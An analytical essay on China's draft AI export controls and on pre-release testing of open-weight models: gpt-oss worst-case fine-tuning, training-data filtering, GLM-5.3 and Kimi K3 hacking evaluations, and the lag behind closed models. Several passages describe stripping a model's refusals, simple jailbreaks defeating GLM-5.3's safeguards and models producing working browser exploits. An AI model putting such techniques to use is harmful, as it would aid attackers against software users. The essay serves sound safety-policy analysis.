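According to Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the Chinese magazine Southern Window, a model's core technology would need a licence if the model used at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute, had at least 2 trillion weights, or had abilities that ranked among the world's ten best. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, reports the same figures. American officials and legislators have also used 10^26 FLOP as a compute threshold.

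A model needs a licence if it meets any one of the tests, so the rule is harder to avoid than a compute threshold alone. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, is below the size limit, but Rong ranks it in the top ten. A company that trained a small model very efficiently could stay under both the size and compute limits and still need a licence if the model ranked high enough. The ranking test also adjusts automatically as models improve, whereas someone has to revise a fixed limit.

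The test is awkward to apply before a release, though, because nobody outside the company can rank a model they haven't seen. Rong does not name an official leaderboard, and the existing ones often disagree. A company about to publish a model with 1.5 trillion weights would have to guess whether the model would rank ninth or twelfth. The model might also fall out of the top ten a month later because competitors had released better ones. The ministry has promised to remove outdated technologies from the catalogue, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026), but a revision every year or two would be far too slow to keep up with these changes in rank.

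Separate rules on training data apply to models of any size. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post by a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, explains that companies could not export models trained on China's "core data" and would need a licence to export those trained on "important data". Chinese law uses these terms for information whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Officials presumably fear that someone with the weights could extract some of this data.

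The draft also covers hacking tools. The state news agency Xinhua carried the ministry's explanation in Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). The draft would ban companies from exporting technology that uses AI to generate malicious code and alter it so that security software no longer recognises it, and would require a licence to export technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery. This division is reasonable because defenders look for vulnerabilities to fix them, and need programs that disguise malware much less. The ministry's spokesperson said that such technology could endanger national security and "the common security of mankind" if non-state groups obtained it.

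The ban's meaning for general-purpose models is less clear. LAMEHUG, the Russian spying program, got its commands from an ordinary Qwen model for programmers, and most capable programming models can write malicious code once someone removes their safeguards. If the ban covered every model with that ability, Alibaba could hardly publish any programming model. The wording suggests that the ban covers only technology made for that purpose, in which case it would not have kept Qwen from the hackers.

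The draft's rules for AI agents depend partly on the agent's purpose. According to Rong, an agent would need a licence if, for example, it could split a task into 20 or more steps with a specified accuracy, or if at least 60 agents could work together at once. The draft would ban the export of high-performance agents designed specially or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. A rule about purpose is workable for agents because the exporter built the agent and knows which customer it was for, whereas the publisher of a general model doesn't know who will download it or why.

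### Online access, private copies and publication

The spokesperson told Xinhua that the main question is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. Suppose Moonshot trains a successor to Kimi K3, also with 2.8 trillion weights, and a bank in Jakarta wants to use it. The successor would exceed the size limit, so Moonshot would need a licence to export it even if it met neither of the other tests. It could easily fall short of the compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If it used the same share of its weights for each token as DeepSeek's V3, it would reach that threshold only after training on about 108 trillion tokens.

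The bank could send its questions to Moonshot's servers in China through an API, a website or an app. Moonshot would not need a licence, because the bank would receive answers while the weights stayed in China. By contrast, the American directive to Anthropic in June treated foreigners' access to an online service as something the government could license.

If the bank wanted the model on its own servers in Jakarta, Moonshot would have to apply for a licence, which the ministry could refuse. If Moonshot served the bank from its own cloud in Singapore, it could get an automatic licence, since the ministry considers that arrangement relatively controllable. Xie and Huang report that "lightweight" deployment on a user's device would not count as an export, which is puzzling because the user still ends up with weights. The ministry probably had compressed versions for phones and laptops in mind,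 but the spokesperson did not say how small such a version must be.

Finally, Moonshot could publish the successor. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases, among other cases, so a company can basically export as soon as it reports. Once the weights were public, the bank could download them without anyone applying for a licence, because the draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. That exclusion also covers Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July. Rong concludes the same about the open versions of Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, which also has more than 2 trillion weights, is not excluded because it is a closed model.

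The automatic licence presumably covers only restricted technology. Liu Hongmei, a lawyer who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies can apply to export restricted technologies but may not export banned ones. A company therefore could not avoid the ban on malware generators by publishing one on Hugging Face.

These rules are backwards as a way to prevent misuse. Moonshot would need permission to give the weights to one bank, which would probably guard them, but it could publish them to the whole world, including the hackers behind LAMEHUG, almost as soon as it had registered the release. A company refused a licence for one customer could apparently publish the model instead, unless the final text prevents this.

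The rules make more sense as a way to protect Chinese industry. A foreign company that privately acquires a Chinese model gains something that Chinese companies may not have, whereas public weights are available to all of them. Rong traces the draft partly to the case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China. Its makers moved their headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta announced that it would buy the company for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. The Chinese authorities ordered the parties to undo the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that the acquisition was off and that it was operating independently again. The deal would have transferred the company's staff and ownership to a single American competitor, which an open release would not have done.

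### What the state gains from registration

Since 16 October, companies have had to register on the commerce ministry's website before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad or license it for use there. They must also register if the technology is about to come under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases by notice. The requirement covers transfers that companies had started but not finished by that date.

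Publishing weights fits the description of licensing because the MIT License, for example, gives people in every country permission to use them. The paperwork fits less well because a company has to name the recipient, destination, intended use and expected price, while an open release lets anyone in any country use the weights for any purpose, free of charge.

Two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, reportedly registered within a week. Yuyuan Tantian, an account close to the government, wrote on 22 October that both had gone through the procedure and completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. In Stan's English report, state media described the two as "cleared" to take their models abroad. The Chinese wording is weaker, and Announcement No. 48 describes a duty to register, not official approval. Yuyuan Tantian is the only source for the news and did not identify the models,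 and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

Even if officials approve every open release, registration tells them in advance which model will leave the country and who is responsible for it. That is useful in China, where an official who dislikes a planned release can telephone the company. Registration also creates an offence that is easy to prove. To punish a developer for an unregistered release, a ministry would need to show only the upload date and the missing form, and not that the model was dangerous, which is harder to prove. The announcement sets no penalty, but few Chinese companies would want to anger the ministry.

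The state may benefit most later, if Beijing decides to refuse some open releases. It would already have a list of covered models, a website, and companies used to reporting before they publish, so it would only have to withdraw the automatic licence from the models that concerned it. A government starting from nothing would have to set all of this up while the next model was waiting to go online.

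Registration is a weak safety measure. The information the announcement lists does not include test results, so an official might learn that a model with 2.8 trillion weights was coming but not whether it could help someone attack a power station. There is also no waiting period, and to test such a model the ministry would need a copy of the weights, enough chips to run it and probably several weeks. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice at least calls for test results.

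### The stricter options Beijing considered

The October draft is less strict on open releases than officials had suggested in the summer. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report from July, describes meetings that the commerce ministry led with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. According to people familiar with the talks, participants discussed limits on the most advanced models, both closed and open, including some unreleased ones. One source said officials also discussed making the theft or leak of AI technology an offence under the national security law. Two sources thought the limits might apply only to future models.

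At a separate roundtable in May, legal experts proposed a tiered system, and a journal of the Supreme People's Court published their discussion. They suggested a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Developers could not publish the most sensitive frontier models, or could offer them only inside China. There is no evidence that the ministry adopted these ideas. The draft's requirement resembles the simple filing but would apply to nearly all open releases.

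Liu and a colleague told Yuyuan Tantian that the technical criteria for AI had changed since the first version several months earlier, and that the published draft reflected many concerns companies had raised. A developer such as Z.ai, which advertises that customers anywhere can run its models themselves, surely had reason to argue for the automatic licence.

### Why Beijing has allowed open releases

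Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing must have judged the risks of models such as DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, since it could have stopped their release by legal or other means. Open releases benefit China considerably. They spread Chinese technology to companies around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and attract investors and staff to start-ups. Chinese developers have too few advanced chips to serve millions of users while training their next models, so it helps if users run the models on their own machines. Cheap open models also make it harder for American companies to charge high prices.

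In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Some observers took this as proof that the policy was settled, but Webster disagrees because Xi's next point was about security and control. Chinese officials have long insisted on both development and security, while accepting that the two can conflict. The October draft supports Webster's reading, since it makes open release easy but keeps mechanisms that the government could use to make it difficult.

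Webster thinks China is unlikely to close its models once dissidents start using them, although people often speculate that it will. Anyone can strip the political restrictions from a downloaded model, but reaching a large Chinese audience still means using platforms that verify users' identities and monitor their posts. Running the most capable models at full capacity can also require millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

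Webster considers a threat to China's own computer systems a much more plausible trigger. A foreign criminal beyond the reach of Chinese police could use a published Chinese model to attack a Chinese hospital. According to Webster, an American and British government assessment found recent top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive hacking, which helps explain why Beijing has not acted. Officials do seem to take the danger seriously. Reuters reported in July that they were deeply worried that Washington might use Anthropic's Mythos against Chinese interests, and a Chinese model with similar abilities would be a strong candidate for refusal.

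The policy could also end if Chinese developers take the lead. China added battery technology to the catalogue when it was confident of its lead, and a solar executive told Global Times that the new draft opens up mature technologies while protecting advanced ones. Publishing weights is a good strategy for developers who are slightly behind, because it wins users from competitors who charge for access. A Chinese developer that was clearly ahead would be giving its lead away, and the state might well object before the company's shareholders did. If the company also had more chips, it could serve those users itself and charge them, which would further weaken the case for open release.

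### Countries that rely on Chinese weights

*What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, published in July by the technology newsletter Gradient Flow, said that Chinese open models were not about to disappear but advised users to stop assuming that every future model would be open. That is still good advice after the October draft, and it matters most in countries that neither train strong models nor have much influence over the countries that do.

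Suppose the tax authority in Kenya runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers because it does not want to send taxpayers' records abroad. If Beijing stopped open releases tomorrow, the authority could keep its copy, fine-tune it on new tax rules and use it for as long as the hardware lasted. But if the model was four months behind the best closed models when releases stopped, it would be sixteen months behind a year later. That might hardly matter for sorting tax returns. It would matter much more for finding weaknesses in the authority's own network, because attackers would be using newer models.

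To catch up, the authority could subscribe to a Chinese model online, which the draft would still allow. But its records would go to a foreign company, and the Chinese government could order that company to cut it off. An American service carries a similar risk, as Anthropic's foreign customers learned in June. Export controls that restrict copies but leave online access unrestricted therefore tend to turn independent users into subscribers, which gives the exporting government more influence over them. Reuters expected limits on overseas access to increase costs for many businesses.

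The draft offers better terms to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025 and leads. Members would get more help with technology exports for training, technology sharing and joint rule-writing. This is a mild form of dividing countries into camps, which Yuyuan Tantian accuses the United States of doing. It would give a government that depended on Chinese models a reason to join.

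It could also try to avoid depending on anyone else. At the rental prices given earlier, the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that DeepSeek needed for V3 would cost about $4.6 million, which most governments could afford. But that figure excludes staff, data and failed experiments, and V3 is almost two years old. Several countries could share the cost of a better model, or pay an existing developer to publish one. For most of them, the cheapest precaution is to store copies of the best available weights and employ a few people who know how to adapt them.

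*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restricting open models displaces risk instead of reducing it, because users who lose one model look for another, perhaps from a developer who tests less carefully. This is a convincing objection to restricting American models while comparable Chinese ones are available. Z.ai had an alternative to Fable ready the day after Washington's directive, and a hacker who cares little about licences would presumably be willing to use a Chinese model.

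The objection is weaker against a Chinese restriction, because Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open weights. If they stopped, a criminal group looking for a substitute might have to accept an older or less capable model. Some groups would try to steal unpublished weights, and others would turn to closed services, which can at least monitor them. The restriction would therefore reduce misuse somewhat, but it would also make the Kenyan tax authority less independent. The groups with the most to hide would probably keep using Kimi K3, because revising the catalogue would not remove the copies they already have.

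## OpenAI's gpt-oss and the testing of a model before publication

China's commerce ministry does not ask Chinese developers for test results when they register an open release. The EU's Code of Practice and the American bills call for tests, but these are useful only if they measure the right thing. OpenAI had to work out what to measure in the summer of 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers trained a copy of the model to be as harmful as they could, and the results helped the company decide whether to release the original.

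### The version an attacker would make

Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often their models refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that a determined attacker will retrain the model first. One of their biology tests shows how misleading a refusal can be. Human experts score about 20% on its questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored higher than the experts.

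The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could not have trained a model like gpt-oss from scratch. At the rental price used earlier, a million dollars buys about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss's original training took 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP, so spending a million dollars would add about 15% to that total, less than half the share that makes someone a provider under the EU's guidelines.

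Wallace's team first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell almost to zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it in biology and in hacking, with tools such as a web browser. They used OpenAI's training methods, which few attackers could match, and did not release the altered weights. OpenAI also tracks a third danger, AI that can improve itself, but the team left it out because they thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level.

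They compared the altered model with other models and with the "High" danger threshold in OpenAI's safety policy. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. The closed model was OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below High. The open models were versions of DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3.

### The results and the decision

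In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than R1 with web access. The altered model answered written questions well but was worse than expert biologists at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

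The best evidence that gpt-oss added something new came from a test OpenAI had built. Scientists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used in the laboratory that were not available online, then introduced errors for the models to diagnose. Both the original gpt-oss and the altered version clearly beat the other open models on this test. On most of the biology tests, though, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the original.

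The extra training in hacking made little difference. On professional-level puzzles from security contests, the improvement was within the margin of error. On simulated computer networks, no model, including o3, succeeded without hints. Most of gpt-oss's failures had little to do with security. It misjudged how long things would take, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but one breaking into a live network would risk being noticed.

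OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold in either area. OpenAI published the weights on 5 August 2025. The researchers thought the release might add a little to what people could do in biology but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI itself set the threshold, ran most of the tests and decided to release the weights.

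### What the test could miss

The researchers gave several reasons why they might have underestimated the model. Their training data was fairly small and didn't cover some areas, such as undiscovered flaws in real software. They also used simple tools, although others had got better results by dividing a task among several AI agents. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some scores were uncertain by several points.

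The comparison with other open models was also uneven, because the team retrained gpt-oss but not the others. A retrained R1 would probably have scored higher, so the study may well overstate what gpt-oss added. When deciding whether to release a model, overstating this is safer than understating it.

A more serious problem is that a test in August 2025 could not measure what people would later do with the weights. Better software around the model, or further training on a newer model's answers, might fix the poor time management that held gpt-oss back. These improvements need not come from attackers. A company that fine-tunes a model to find bugs for honest customers may also make it better at breaking into computer systems.

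GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model, shows how useful it can be to keep testing a model after publication. About two months after Z.ai published it, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new experiment on the browser Firefox. The researchers gave the model security fixes that Firefox's developers had made public but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

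A release rule therefore needs a safety margin. If officials consider a score of 60 dangerous and expect later tools and training to add 10 points, they should block the release of any model that scores 50 or higher. The margin is hard to choose because nobody can measure improvements that have not happened yet.

### Removing dangerous material before training

Later fine-tuning would be less worrying if the model had never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, tests filtering this material out of the training data instead of teaching a finished model to refuse. It found that filtering made open-weight models more resistant to tampering. An attacker has to find the missing material and teach it to the model, which takes more data, computing and expertise than undoing refusal training.

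OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that removing only part of the biology data from a model's training achieves little. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets for the model to about half their size. Wallace's team trained gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and did the same with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that OpenAI had trained without those cuts. Both models then did about equally well in biology. This is not very surprising, because if 1,000 documents explain a procedure, halving the data leaves 500, and even a filter that removes 99% of them leaves 10.

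The same fact can also appear in many forms. The appendix to *Deep Ignorance* includes prompts that instruct a language model to rewrite a scientific document as a lecture or a multiple-choice exam. A filter that recognises the original document might miss both versions.

A user can also get around filtering by pasting a document into a request or connecting the model to a search engine. OpenAI's results suggest this matters a good deal, because most of the altered model's gains in biology came from removing its refusals and training it to use a web browser. Filtering is still worthwhile for knowledge hard to find online, but testers should examine a filtered model both on its own and with a library of relevant documents.

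The developer has to decide before training begins whether to filter the training data. A government that first hears of a model when it is ready for release can refuse the release, but changing the training data would require the developer to start training again.

### When a developer tests and publishes anyway

OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because it was poor at hacking. A year later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after finding that it was good at hacking. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which measures how well models find known security flaws. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both scored lower. On ExploitBench, which measures how well models turn flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.3 trailed only those two among the models Z.ai tested.

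*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.3's 320 billion weights under the MIT License after two weeks of tests with its security partners. At half a byte per weight, the model takes up 160 gigabytes and fits on two H200 chips, while Kimi K3 needs ten. At the rental price used earlier, two chips cost $4 an hour, so many groups that could not run Kimi K3 could run GLM-5.3.

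The journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai justified publishing the model by arguing that small security teams and open-source software developers should have advanced defensive tools, which otherwise only the customers of a few developers of closed models would get. Z.ai also said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, though anyone running their own copy can leave those systems out.

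Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but they also cite a US government assessment that found GLM-5.3 exceptionally capable at hacking for an open-weight model.

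A duty to test would probably not have changed Z.ai's decision, because the company had tested the model and knew the scores. To prevent the release, a government would have needed a rule on which scores are too high and the power to enforce it in China.

Officials can sometimes test a Chinese model before its weights are public. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it together. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

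In an exercise with 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models managed it for 20 of the flaws on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

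These results would have helped a regulator decide whether to allow publication. But the testers could run only some of their usual tests, partly because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and Moonshot did not have to wait for their report. A developer that launches a model and publishes its weights on the same day leaves no time for this kind of test.

### Marginal risk and small steps

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models to estimate its marginal risk, the harm that its release would add. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed a six-step way to assess marginal risk, and *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps.

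In the case of the group in state C that wrote fake bank messages, an assessor would first specify the threat, which is convincing email fraud. The assessor would then examine how much of this fraud would happen without open models, and how well banks and spam filters would cope with it. The next steps are to look for evidence that publishing the weights makes the fraud worse, consider how hard the extra fraud would be to stop, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. A criminal who already writes perfect English gains very little from the model, while one who wrote clumsy messages may gain a lot.

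When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed the research in early 2024, they found too little evidence to say how much open models added to dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That finding is now dated because the models of early 2024 were far weaker than today's. Their framework for assessing this added risk is still useful because it requires people to state what they are comparing a release with.

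The choice of comparison matters because many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a regulator scores hacking ability out of 100, considers 60 dangerous and approves any model that scores no more than five points above the best open one. The best open model scores 42. Developers then publish models that score 46, 50, 54, 58 and 62. Each scores four points more than the one before, so the regulator approves them all, even though the last is above the danger level.

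One solution is to add an absolute limit, so that the regulator would block the model that scored 62, however small its improvement. Wallace and colleagues also recommend considering absolute risk, because a series of releases could reach a dangerous level without any clear jump.

Another approach is to keep the comparison fixed. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* refers to a world without open models when it describes the second and third steps. On that reading, a developer cannot count earlier open releases as part of the baseline. It could still compare its model with closed ones, as OpenAI did when it used a version of o3 without refusals to represent what attackers might get by tricking a closed service. This probably overstates what attackers can get, because the provider of a closed model may notice the trick and close the attacker's account.

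Supporters of comparing each release with the last can reasonably reply that if a model scoring 58 is already public, withholding one that scores 62 only denies criminals a four-point improvement. That may be a sensible reason for one company to publish one model. But a government makes rules for every developer it can reach, so it can stop the series of releases before a model scores 62. How much that achieves depends on whether developers in other countries will publish a similar model soon afterwards.

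The scores also leave out cost. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long hacking exercise costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model. An attacker could make 71 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus 4.5. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 76% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and defenders would probably detect the attack long before the seventy-first, but a model can still add to the risk without getting the highest score.

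### How far open models trail closed ones

How soon a similar open model will appear depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI tried to measure this lag for hacking in July 2026. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

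The lag depends partly on which ability researchers measure. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, and to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, so it was six months behind overall and four months behind on hacking. UK AISI and CAISI reported only that Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 and well below the leading American models, and did not convert its scores into months.

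By October, the measured lag on hacking looked longer. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry found that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The difference from AISI's result may reflect different tests. But two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made unusually large advances in hacking in April, and AISI had warned against using its figure to predict how soon open models would match them. Barry's figure is also much less flattering to GLM-5.3 than the two scores Z.ai announced, which is a good reason not to let developers choose their own tests.

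In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured general ability on a single scale and counted each open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. By 3 December it was 93 days, though the model had not changed. A lag measured this way grows by one day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so the measurement date can matter as much as the method.

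Tests with public questions may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that draws on 17 sets of tests, found a lag of four to six months when the questions were public and eight to ten months when they were private. Some developers may have trained on the public questions, intentionally or not, so a regulator would be wise to keep its test questions secret.

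A lag in months can also mean a large or small difference in ability, depending on how fast models improve. Mozilla, which advocates open models, measured ability in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) by the length of the tasks that models can complete, and found that open models lagged closed ones by about 4.4 months. The length of the tasks that closed models could complete was doubling every 5.5 months, so at any moment they could complete tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models could.

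Biology is harder to assess from these figures. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the non-profit SaferAI found GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks. "A few months" is too vague for a release rule, and a rule based on the wrong estimate could do the most damage in biology.

### What a halt in one country would buy

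Raschka's figures allow an estimate of what one country would gain by stopping its developers from publishing new weights. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Suppose a closed model first shows a dangerous ability on 1 January 2027. If the lags stay the same, a Chinese developer publishes a model with that ability 93 days later, on 4 April, and an American developer does so after 177 days, on 27 June. If only China halts open releases, the first open model with the ability appears on 27 June, a delay of 84 days. If only the United States halts them, the first one still appears on 4 April, so there is no delay. If both countries halt them, the date depends on developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, or on a leak.

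This calculation assumes that the lags are stable, which they are not. Measured on the day each model came out, the lags were 64 and 175 days, a difference of 111 days instead of 84. The calculation also assumes that general ability is a good guide to dangerous ability. The hacking figures from AISI and Barry are for Chinese models, so they do not measure how much further behind American open models are on hacking.

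The calculation also assumes that American developers would keep the same pace after a Chinese halt. They might slow down without new Chinese models to study, or speed up because customers who wanted open weights had no other suppliers. Finally, it assumes that the halt would be complete. If an employee leaked the weights of one strong Chinese model, that could eliminate the 84 days immediately.

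If China had stopped new releases on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have remained the best open model until an American one overtook it. If the lags held, that would have happened in late February, about 84 days later.

The zero also understates how useful an American halt would be, because American developers have stronger models that they have chosen not to publish. On 3 December, the best public closed model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. If Anthropic published its weights, the 93-day lag would disappear. An American release rule could prevent that, even though it could not slow Moonshot. Such a change in strategy is possible. Mozilla noted in September that a major American developer had recently returned to publishing weights.

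The value of a delay depends on how people use it. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare while the most capable models are still available only through services that can monitor their users. Anthropic gave early access to Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. But finding and fixing a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the update reaches their computer. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox exploited that interval, so an extra 84 days would help most if software companies also delivered updates faster.
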